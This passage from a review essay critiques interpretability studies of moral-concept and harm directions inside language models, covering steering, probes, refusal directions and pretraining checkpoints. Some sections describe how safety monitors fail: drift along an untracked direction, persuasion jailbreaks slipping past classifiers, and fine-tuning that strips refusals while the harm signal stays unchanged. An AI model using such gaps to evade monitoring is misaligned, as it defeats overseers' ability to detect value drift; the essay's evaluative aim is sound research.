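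The paper concludes that the separate directions support pluralist theories over a single dimension of harm. This goes further than the evidence, because the study does not build a general harm direction and test what remains of the five directions after removing it. The paper also leaves open how its results fit the Theory of Dyadic Morality, and it warns in an appendix against reading the geometry as a direct test of Moral Foundations Theory in people.

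### What a shifted questionnaire shows

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues added them to the activations while the models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They set the strength as a fraction $\rho$ of the average activation length at that layer and tried seven values from −0.2 to 0.2. Each item's score is the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the model's probability for each. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with $\rho$ when its own direction was added.

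The linearity result is less impressive than it sounds. The team tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those that passed a test for linearity, so "68 of 70" means that at least one layer passed in 68 cases. Small changes to a smooth function's input also tend to have roughly linear effects, whatever the direction represents.

The effects could also be small. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.41 in the base model and 1.42 in the instruct model. At the maximum steering strength of 0.2, these slopes give shifts of about 0.08 and 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The strongest steering lowered scores on the MMLU exam by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested, so the shifts did not come from general damage to the models.

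A more serious gap is that the main results include only each direction's effect on its own foundation. A direction that made the model rate everything higher would also pass this test. Showing that the care direction moves care answers more than authority answers would require measuring each direction's effect on every foundation, along with the effects of steering with unrelated directions.

A second experiment partly fills this gap. The team steered the models along the difference between care and authority and gave them a questionnaire on Schwartz's basic values, adjusting the scores for a general tendency to give high ratings. Psychological theory predicts that moving toward care should raise benevolence and lower conformity, among other changes. The change was in the predicted direction in 76% of the 84 combinations of model and outcome. Some outcomes are averages of others, so these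 are fewer than 84 independent tests. Results varied greatly between models. Four of the 14 models matched every prediction, while the base version of Mistral-7B matched none. The prediction about political views held only in those four.

Together, these results support the claim that, in many models, the directions can shift stated values in ways that make psychological sense. They provide little evidence about whether the models rely on the directions when they give advice or carry out a task, because the experiments measured values with explicit questionnaire items and never removed the directions.

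Steering with combinations of ten sparse autoencoder features had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. The features are therefore useful for changing the model's answers, even if some of their labels are doubtful.

### What changed between base and instruct models

All five directions already separated the Reddit posts to some degree in the base models, so assistant training did not create them. The effect of that training varied by model family. Yu and colleagues measured the change at the layer where the base model separated the posts best. Separation rose by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34.

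This comparison favours the base model. If we choose the layer where one model scores highest, we should expect the other to score somewhat lower there even if training had no real effect. Rises in score after training are therefore stronger evidence of a real change than falls are.

Llama's directions also became more consistent. The share of layers where posts scored on the wrong side fell from 33% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 25% to 3% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Most other model families changed much less.

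Steering showed a similar split. It shifted questionnaire answers two to four times as much in the Qwen base models as in their instruct versions, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B it shifted the instruct versions' answers more. Some of this difference may reflect how well each model handles questionnaires, which base models are not trained to answer. A change that is normal during post-training in one family could be unusual in another, so each family probably needs its own baseline for monitoring.

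### A shared component and its limits

Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tests more directly whether the foundations have something in common. The study adds liberty as a sixth foundation and uses three base models from the Allen Institute for AI. For each foundation, a probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. In OLMo-2 1B, the six probes had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26. The average for six probes of non-moral concepts, such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality, was 0.013.

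To see what 0.26 means, suppose each foundation's direction $u_i$ combines a shared direction $m$ with a private direction $p_i$, all perpendicular and of length 1:

$$u_i = \sqrt{c}\,m + \sqrt{1-c}\,p_i, \qquad u_i\cdot u_j = c$$

With $c = 0.26$, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared, and the other three quarters are specific to one foundation. Taken at face value, this fits neither a single moral concept nor six unrelated ones.

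The shared part could be an artefact if every probe were only detecting that a text isn't neutral. Reblitz-Richardson reduced this risk by pairing each moral sentence with its own neutral version. The pairing matters because, in a further experiment, the average cosine between non-moral probes rose to 0.53 when they all used the same pool of neutral sentences.

But the shared part may still be emotion, since moral sentences are often emotionally charged. The paper acknowledges that it does not control for this. The non-moral comparison also seems too easy, because tense and sentiment have no obvious reason to share a direction, whereas the foundations are all varieties of one thing. Six kinds of illness or six kinds of sport would make a fairer comparison, because they too should have something in common.

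The sample size limits the other half of the result, the apparent differences between foundations. Each probe learned from 32 pairs, or 64 sentences, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Many directions separate so few sentences perfectly, so the one that a probe finds depends partly on accidents of wording. Such errors also make directions look more different than they are. If each estimated direction has a cosine of $r$ with the true one, and the errors are unrelated, then

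$$\text{expected measured cosine} \approx r^2 \times \text{true cosine}$$

With $r = 0.5$, two foundations with exactly the same true direction would have a measured cosine of only 0.25.

Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on 200 random resamples of the 32 pairs. From layer 6 onward, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the originals, with one marginal exception. This suggests that the directions are fairly stable under small changes to the training set, but every resample draws on the same 32 pairs, so the test can't show what would happen with new sentences.

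A comparison across datasets is a better test. For OLMo-2 7B, the study used differences of means to build a second set of directions from 30 scenarios written by psychologists. The two directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41, although a shared set of neutral texts probably inflates this number. The second set of directions must be noisy, since each rests on just five scenarios. Still, much of what these directions encode seems to come from the dataset rather than the foundation. The probes are therefore better evidence that the foundations share something than that the model represents them separately.

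The study also grouped the activations without using the labels. The resulting clusters barely matched the foundations, with a score of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So even if a trained probe can find the foundations, they are not the main way moral sentences differ inside this model.

### Which foundations lie close together

Neither study found the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory expects. Reblitz-Richardson's formal test could not have produced a statistically significant result, because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the predicted grouping were the best of the ten, its p-value would be 0.10. The smallest p-value in the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.40. These results don't support the prediction, but they can't rule out a small effect.

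Yu and colleagues compared the foundations in pairs and found that loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. In 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory puts fairness and care in the same group. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations, also in 12 models. Overall, the foundations fell into roughly three groups: care; sanctity; and fairness, loyalty and authority.

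Reblitz-Richardson describes a different pattern, in which care and sanctity often end up in the same cluster. But the underlying cosines agree with Yu and colleagues better than this description suggests. These are the values for the last layer of OLMo-2 1B, leaving out liberty:

| | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Fairness | | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
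| Loyalty | | | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Authority | | | | 0.30 |

Fairness, loyalty and authority have an average cosine of 0.35 with one another. Pairs that include care or sanctity average 0.21, and the cosine between care and sanctity is only 0.20. A clustering method may group care and sanctity together mainly because the other foundations are closer to each other.

A third study also found loyalty and authority hard to separate. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1 to sort sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. The probe reached 65.6% accuracy, far above the 10% expected from guessing, but it often confused authority with loyalty. The overlap between the two is the most dependable finding about the geometry, because three studies with different texts and models agree on it. It is unclear whether the models treat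 loyalty and authority as similar moral concerns or whether texts about both simply mention the same armies, governments and families.

### The same concepts in English and Chinese

If a moral direction reflected only English wording, it should fail in another language, so Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on English and Chinese sentences and tested each on the other language. Gemini 3 Pro wrote both sets of sentences around words from an English or a Chinese dictionary of moral terms.

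Probes for sanctity vices, such as defiling a temple, transferred well both ways between English and Chinese. The Chinese probes did better on English than the English probes did on Chinese for care (by about 28 percentage points) and for loyalty vices, such as betrayal (29 points). The reverse was true for sanctity virtues (30 points) and authority virtues (22 points). Probes for fairness vices, loyalty virtues and authority vices transferred poorly both ways.

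The successful transfers are good evidence that some of the signal does not depend on English words. The differences are much harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues suggest cultural explanations, such as Chinese texts reflecting *ren*, a Confucian idea of benevolence that is broader than avoiding harm. But the same label also covers different things in the two dictionaries. The Chinese examples of loyalty include an official who refuses bribes, which would more likely fall under fairness in the English dictionary. A probe could fail on such a sentence even if the model represented it identically in both languages.

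The training sets also differed in size, with 11,014 Chinese sentences and 4,208 English ones. The larger set could have helped the Chinese probes, but it can't explain why the English probes transferred better for sanctity and authority virtues. Translating one set of sentences into the other language would remove both problems.

The same study gives some of the information about side effects that the questionnaire experiment lacked. Each of its steering vectors points from the vice to the virtue of one foundation. Adding the sanctity vector raised the probe's reading for sanctity virtue by 0.313, and the care vector raised care virtue by 0.113. But the fairness and loyalty vectors also raised authority virtue, and all the vectors lowered the reading for sanctity vice. Steering thus had a targeted effect but also caused a more general shift from bad toward good.

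### When two foundations conflict

Many difficult moral choices involve more than one foundation. A nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, for example, puts care ahead of authority. For each of the 15 pairs of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish 20 such dilemmas from neutral text. If a model builds its representation of a dilemma from the two foundations in conflict, the probe's direction should lie close to the plane that the two foundations' directions span.

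Only a small part of the dilemma direction lay in the plane of its own two foundations. Averaged over all layers of OLMo-2 1B, that part was 9.1% of the direction's squared length, compared with 3.9% for the planes of unrelated pairs and about 0.1% for a random direction. Dilemmas that shared a foundation were also more similar to each other than those that did not, with average cosines of 0.273 and 0.196 at the layer where the difference was largest. Both foundations usually contributed about equally. A mixture-of-experts model and the 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

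The model's representation of a dilemma therefore contains some trace of its parts. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 90% or so as a representation of the conflict itself. This is possible, but writing style and noise are simpler explanations. The dilemmas are short stories while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and according to the paper, this difference probably explains why the two kinds of direction form separate clusters. With only 16 training pairs per dilemma, some of the remainder must also be noise.

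### Ethical theories, framing and verdicts

Foundations are only one way to divide up morality. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes them, as areas of moral concern, from consequentialism and deontology, which are forms of moral argument. A model could have one concept of harm and still distinguish an argument about rules from one about outcomes.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested whether models represent the framing of a moral question separately from the verdict. Half of the questions cited a rule and half mentioned outcomes. In each half, the correct answer was "acceptable" as often as "unacceptable". In three instruct models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Shi found one direction for the framing and another for the verdict. Readings along the framing direction correlated with the framing at 0.88 to 0.98, but with the correct verdict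 at no more than 0.03.

The balanced design partly guarantees this independence. When framing and verdict are uncorrelated in the data, a reading that correlates strongly with one can correlate only weakly with the other. In Mistral-7B, the reading's correlation with framing was 0.978, so its correlation with the verdict could not have exceeded about 0.21.

It is also doubtful that the first direction detects a style of *reasoning*. On 32 new questions with fresh wording, the framing probe got 19 right (59.4%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five, and a simple keyword search got 75% right. On neutral prompts, the direction was unrelated to whether the model's own reasoning appealed to rules or outcomes.

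*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar problem with probes for five ethical frameworks in six models. The deontology probes partly worked on scenarios about virtue, while the commonsense morality probes failed badly on scenarios about justice. But the probes depended partly on the templates of the test questions, so some of these differences may come from how the questions were written.

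In Shi's steering experiments, adding the framing direction in Qwen2.5-7B made "acceptable" more likely for all four combinations of framing and correct verdict, and the average shift was more than twice that from two random directions. So a direction that carries almost no information about the correct verdict can still change the verdict the model gives. Removing the framing and verdict directions had almost no selective effect, which suggests that the model has other ways to reach the same answers.

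*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports a related pattern on a larger scale, across six moral systems and 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system has its own direction, but all six lie in a small shared subspace that the models use to endorse or reject an action. Researchers can substitute one system's direction for another's within this subspace when they intervene, although some substitutions work better than others. The subspace already exists in base models, and supervised fine-tuning reshapes it more than later preference training does.

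Two directions can be distinct and still have the same effect on a model's verdict, as an invented example in two dimensions shows. Suppose the direction for one moral system is (0.6, 0.8), the direction for another is (0.6, −0.8), and the verdict computed in later layers depends only on the first entry. The cosine between the directions is −0.28, so a probe can easily tell them apart, but adding either one raises the verdict by 0.6.

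This result is compatible with the claim by Yu and colleagues that steering acts on distinct foundations. Their main experiment measured only each direction's effect on its own foundation, so it could not have detected whether a direction also affected other foundations. The two studies also divide morality differently, and nobody has yet run the same substitution test on foundations.

For a monitor of value drift, substitution is a greater concern than the number of moral concepts. In the example, if training moves a model's activations by 1 along the second direction, a monitor that tracks only the first will register a small decrease (−0.28) while the verdict rises by 0.6. The conference paper similarly points out that a defence relying on a single moral direction can miss an attack along another direction in the shared subspace. Tracking several directions, or the whole subspace, would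 reduce this risk.

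## Do harm detectors respond to harm, to refusal or to wording?

Harmful requests tend to be worded differently from harmless ones, and assistant models tend to refuse the harmful ones. A harm detector could be responding to the harm, the wording or the refusal, so a monitor built on it might not be tracking a moral concept.

### Probes that learn the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones in seven instruct models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and the malicious ones from BeaverTailsEval, a safety test set. The probe for Gemma-3-4b-it, which used the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token, correctly classified 99.6% of held-out prompts from these two sources. But it flagged only 29.5% of the malicious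 prompts in HarmBench and 34.2% of those in AdvBench, neither of which was used in training. The probes for the other six models flagged at most 43.4% of the malicious prompts in either collection.

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so these numbers are the share of prompts that scored above a fixed threshold. They can't be compared with the accuracy of guessing on a balanced test, and a threshold that suits one collection can be too high for another. The same probe also wrongly flagged 15.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a second collection of harmless instructions. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, flagging 29.5% of HarmBench and 15.4% of Dolly corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, so the probe would probably still be poor with a better threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe flagged 18.6% of Dolly but only 10.5% of HarmBench, which a badly placed threshold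 alone can't explain.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) reports a similar drop. Probes for subcategories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 89% accuracy on ordinary test prompts but only 60% on prompts from a different distribution.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in three studies. In the first, they replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses counts of words and short word sequences instead of activations. Its accuracy on prompts from the training sources ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. High accuracy on this test therefore can't show whether a probe detects harm or vocabulary, though the result doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words as the classifier.

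In the second study, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In the third, GPT-4o also rephrased these cleaned prompts. The probes were trained on the original malicious prompts and on Alpaca. The correct answer for every cleaned or rephrased prompt is "harmless".

| Source of malicious prompts | Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, cleaned | Accuracy, cleaned and rewritten |
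|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench | Gemma-3-4b-it | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes therefore called most of the cleaned prompts malicious, even though nothing harmful was left in them. Individual words also affected the results. The third study also tested the probes on the safe half of XSTest, which consists of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of these questions.

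The results on the cleaned prompts are strong evidence against these probes. The recovery after rewriting is weaker evidence, because the study rewrote only harmless prompts. A probe that classified any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also do well in the last column. Maruyama and Pace, who reused these prompts in *harmfulness directions in olmo*, noticed that rewriting only one of the two classes creates a new difference between them that a probe can use, even in a barely trained model.

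When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, Gemma-3-4b-it correctly classified 99.2% of AdvBench and 98.5% of HarmBench, and it made almost no mistakes on the harmless collections. The model can therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe may have failed because it learned to detect something other than harm, or because the model forms an explicit judgement only when asked for one. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) is consistent with both explanations. It reports that probes transfer better when the prompt ends with an instruction to classify it, but it does not claim that the improved probes detect true harmfulness.

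### Why held-out prompts are not enough

A good score on held-out prompts shows that a probe has not just memorised its training prompts, but it may still have learned a quirk of the datasets. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives an extreme example. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, and almost no Alpaca prompt ends in any punctuation. A rule that uses only the final character separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99, and it would do just as well on new prompts from the same sources.

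A simple invented model shows how a probe can pass this test and then fail in the way that Wang and colleagues observed. Let $H$ be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be 1 for a prompt in the typical style of the malicious collection, and suppose the probe computes

$$s = 0.3\,H + 0.7\,C$$

and flags everything above 0.5. In the training sources, $H$ and $C$ are always equal, so harmful prompts score 1 and harmless ones 0. A cleaned prompt has the style without the harm. It scores 0.7, a false alarm. A harmful prompt in a new style scores 0.3, and the probe misses it. Yet the activations contain $H$ as a separate quantity all along, and the probe had no reason to isolate it because the training data never separated it from $C$.

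Separating harm from wording requires data in which the two vary independently. Matched pairs do this for vocabulary if the same alarming words appear in both the harmful and the harmless prompt. Paraphrasing does it for style if both kinds of prompt are paraphrased. A third control is to test the probe on constructions absent from its training data, such as sentences whose moral status depends on how familiar words combine. Since no set of prompts is perfectly matched, the probe should also be compared with a classifier that uses only the words, on the same test. Only the probe's margin over this classifier is evidence that the activations add information beyond vocabulary.

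Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied most of these controls to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes trained on XSTest, which includes both safe prompts and unsafe counterparts, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by the kind of alarming words they contain, trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On the same test set, the probes of Wang and colleagues flagged up to 80% of the safe prompts. The main difference between the two studies is probably the training data, since Alpaca has no examples of alarming words in harmless requests.

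Tsatsos then tested the probes on 2,474 prompts from other sources, and the margin over the text-only classifier fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are not. Some of these prompts may be mislabeled, because the benchmark's own moderation process decided which were safe. Even so, a detector trained on carefully matched prompts seems to respond partly to how harmful a text sounds. Its advantage over a text-only classifier depends on the model and the test.

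Other results look better for detectors but are less well controlled. After removing the final punctuation, Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The average AUROC for separating harmful requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, another collection of such requests, was 0.96 against Alpaca prompts and about 0.98 against the safe XSTest prompts.

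This seems to contradict the collapse that Wang and colleagues reported. The results differ partly because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and perhaps also because of the training prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of direct instructions, so a direction that captured the style of one would transfer to the other. BeaverTailsEval contains many questions, and a probe that learned to distinguish those questions from Alpaca's instructions would miss harmful instructions.

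The comparison with XSTest doesn't settle the question either, because the harmful prompts still come from a different collection and are phrased differently. The collections differ in so many ways that even a random direction, with its sign chosen to fit the data, reached an AUROC of 0.74 in one model.

### Separating harm from refusal

Even with better-matched wording, a harm detector could be responding to refusal. An instruct model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two could represent the coming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The accepted harmful instructions should cluster with other harmful instructions if the signal represents harm, and with other accepted instructions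 if it represents refusal.

They took activations at two positions. One is the last token of the user's instruction. The other is the last token of the whole input, which comes after some fixed tokens that the chat format adds. When Zhao and colleagues left these fixed tokens out, the models refused far fewer harmful instructions, which suggests that much of the refusal forms there. At each position, the team compared an activation $h$ with the averages for instructions that the model had handled correctly:

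$$\Delta(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

At the end of the instruction, $\Delta$ tracked whether the instruction was harmful. Accepted harmful instructions were closer to the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions were closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the end of the input, $\Delta$ tracked whether the model refused. Accepted harmful instructions were now closer to the accepted harmless ones, and refused harmless instructions were closer to the refused harmful ones.

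The result for refused harmless instructions is also some evidence that the signal at the end of the instruction detects more than alarming words. Models often refuse harmless requests because they contain such words. If the signal detected only those words, these requests should have been grouped with the harmful ones, but they were not. The two groups could still differ in phrasing, however.

Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the input. The model may represent harm there too, and may have misjudged the instructions it handles wrongly. To test this, they steered models with a harm direction taken from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction taken from the end of the input. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the two could not be distinguished by refusal rates alone.

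They therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The two directions now push towards opposite answers, because the model has to use an agreeable word to call a prompt harmful and a word of refusal to call it harmless. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

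This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change how harmful the model judges a request to be. Zhao and colleagues also tried a harmful request, and adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction seems to promote refusal words whatever the question, so it would have produced "No" for the cake even if it had also made the model see the request as more harmful. The test also can't rule out that the harm direction represents something like "this text mentions dangerous things", from which the model then infers that the prompt could cause harm.

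In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1. This should be interpreted cautiously because the directions come from different positions. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction taken across all the tokens of a prompt with one taken at the end of the formatted input, and found an average angle of 73 degrees. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to the kind of activation used to find the other. So two directions with a large angle between them can still detect the same thing in a given dataset.

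The same paper has a more convincing result from models whose parameters had been edited to remove the refusal direction. The AUROCs for harm detection in these models were within 0.003 of those in the unedited ones, so the detector can't have depended much on the refusal mechanism.

Later papers also distinguish harm from refusal. *LLM-VA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, describes the judgement that an input is safe and the decision to answer it as nearly perpendicular directions. *HARC* (2026) trains models to couple harm and refusal more closely. Refusal itself may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds many distinct refusal directions, though steering along any of them has much the same effect.

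### Refusal directions and grammar

A refusal direction can also respond more to a sentence's grammar than to its harmfulness. In an informal experiment on nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, the experimenter derived the direction from stock phrases of refusal and agreement, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and then measured 80 matched sentences along it. Half were commands and half were statements, and half of each were harmful. On average, whether a sentence was a command or a statement accounted for 64% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained, and harmfulness for 8%.

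The experiment included a second direction, built from pairs of harmful and harmless commands, which also followed grammar far more than content. This may be a result of the method rather than a problem with harm detectors in general. The method used the first principal component of the differences within pairs, which is the axis along which the differences vary most. The standard calculation first subtracts the average difference, which is the harm direction that a difference-of-means method would use.

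The first result is harder to dismiss, although it applies to directions derived from short phrases, not to those Zhao and colleagues derived from whole instructions. Most safety test sets contain only requests, so a detector that does well on them may behave quite differently on a description of the same harmful act. A monitor used on a model's own answers will have to process many such descriptions.

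### A detector inside the model and a detector outside it

Zhao and colleagues turned their harm signal into a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a prompt harmful or harmless based on the model's activation at the end of the instruction. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe content. The test included jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time.

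This comparison suggests that the internal signal persists through a large change in phrasing, since persuasive prompts are worded very differently from plain requests. But all the persuasion prompts were harmful, so the percentages are again hit rates at a fixed threshold, and a detector that flags more prompts of every kind will score higher. Latent Guard also did well on harmless instructions that the models had refused, so it was not flagging everything. Harmless prompts in the same persuasive style would have been a better control.

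In Llorente-Saguer's benchmark, which uses plainly worded English prompts, the order is reversed:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's directions (average of 12 models) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The last column matters more in practice, because most prompts that a deployed model receives are harmless and even a low false-alarm rate flags many of them by mistake. Latent Guard misses more than two in five harmful prompts at this setting, despite an AUROC of 0.96. Neither benchmark shows that one kind of detector is better overall. Internal detectors seem to do better when the phrasing hides the harm, and trained classifiers when it doesn't. An internal detector also adds much less delay if the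 model is processing the prompt anyway. Llorente-Saguer measured an extra 4 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 90 for a separate classifier.

### Can both findings be right?

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns, while Zhao and colleagues report a robust internal signal for harm. Differences in token position or layer are probably not the main reason they disagree. Both teams used the last token of the instruction. Wang and colleagues mostly probed the last layer, but a probe on a middle layer of Gemma-3-4b-it caught only 38.4% of AdvBench, compared with 34.2% for the last layer. More flexible classifiers also failed on the cleaned prompts. Base and instruct models gave similar results, so assistant training does not explain the failure either.

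The tests explain more of the difference. Wang and colleagues varied wording and content but did not separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues did separate them, but their grouping of correct and mistaken responses does not fully separate harm from wording. The papers also make claims about different things. A probe trained on badly chosen data can rely on phrasing even if the activations contain a usable signal for harm, as in the invented example with $H$ and $C$. Wang and colleagues got near-perfect answers by asking the models directly, which suggests that such a signal does exist, at least after the question is asked.

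Most plausibly, models represent something close to harm separately from refusal, and a typical detector responds to it but also, to a large extent, to wording. The results from Tsatsos give the best indication so far of how much each contributes. No study here combines matched wording with the mistaken refusals and acceptances that Zhao and colleagues used. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, using harmful and harmless requests with the same vocabulary and phrasing, and splitting both groups by whether the model refused.

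Wording is a smaller problem when monitoring training than when filtering prompts, provided that the monitor uses the same prompts at every checkpoint. A change in the detector's reading then can't come from a change in the prompts. The change is still hard to interpret, because training could have altered how the model represents questions or commands rather than harm. If the monitor uses the model's own answers instead, a change in style could look like a change in values.

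The separation of harm from refusal is a more serious problem for monitoring drift. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the internal harm signal hardly changed. A filter such as Latent Guard can therefore keep working after someone has trained the refusals away. But a monitor that tracked only the harm signal would have shown almost no drift in a model that would now help with nearly anything. A refusal detector might have missed the change too, since Zhao and colleagues describe the internal refusal signal as also little changed. Detecting the change would have required comparing what the model recognised as harmful with what it then agreed to do.

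## When do moral concepts form, and do they stay put during pretraining?

A monitor can compare two checkpoints only if the concept it tracks exists in both, and it can reuse an old direction only if that direction still identifies the concept in the newer checkpoint. Three studies from 2026 tested these conditions on models from the Allen Institute for AI. All three found some signal within the first 1% of pretraining, but they differ on when the signal starts to reflect more than wording and when researchers can use it to change what a model writes.

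### Moral words first, then combinations of words

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every thousand steps from step 0 to step 36,000. A step is one update of the model's parameters, here using about 2 million tokens. At every checkpoint and layer, the study trained a new linear probe to distinguish moral from neutral sentences in 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Averaged over the 16 layers, the probes' accuracy was 59% before any training, 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, and then stayed near 95%. The checkpoints cover about the first 3% of pretraining, and accuracy levelled off within the first 0.4%.

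The probe could do this by reacting to single words such as "betrayed". A classifier that only counts words got 86% on the same sentences. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs in which the action stays the same and its moral status depends on the milder words around it. One pair contrasts giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger with giving it to a wealthy one. Probes for sentiment and grammaticality served as comparisons.

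| What the probe detects | Accuracy of counting words | First step with 70% probe accuracy | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning from combined words | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammaticality | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probes reached 70% earliest on the dataset where counting words is most useful, and later on each dataset where it is less useful. The timing may therefore reflect how hard each dataset is rather than separate stages of moral learning, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The probe for combined words also reached 70% anywhere from step 4,000 to step 7,000, depending on which pairs were in the test set.

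A transfer test gives better evidence that the model combines words. Each of the 200 pairs varies the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles in an action. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three of these categories and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. On the finished model, the probe was 85% accurate on the held-out category and the word counter was 60% accurate. During pretraining, the probe's accuracy on this test rose from 55% at initialization to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000, and hardly changed after that.

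The probe can't have memorised the contrasting words, but it may still rely on something they have in common. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant words, and a model's activations will reflect that even if the model never combines them with the rest of the sentence. A classifier that counts words can't use this similarity because it treats all words as unrelated. The loaf of bread example partly answers this worry, because "hungry" is the less pleasant word but belongs to the kinder act, and transfer reached at least 80% for each of the four categories. Averaging word vectors would still have been a fairer baseline than counting words.

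This order, from single words to combinations, fits other findings about pretraining. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia, another family of models with public checkpoints, using a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that breaks down the activations of many checkpoints at once. For a given text, each feature has the same strength at every checkpoint but a separate direction for each one. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while most of those that depend on wider context appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But the trend is loose. In Pythia-160M, the correlation between a feature's complexity, as rated by a language model, and the time of its peak was 0.31. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features in Pythia-1B continue to change from detectors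 of particular tokens into more abstract grammatical ones after accuracy has levelled off.

### Fragility, and the effect of activation size

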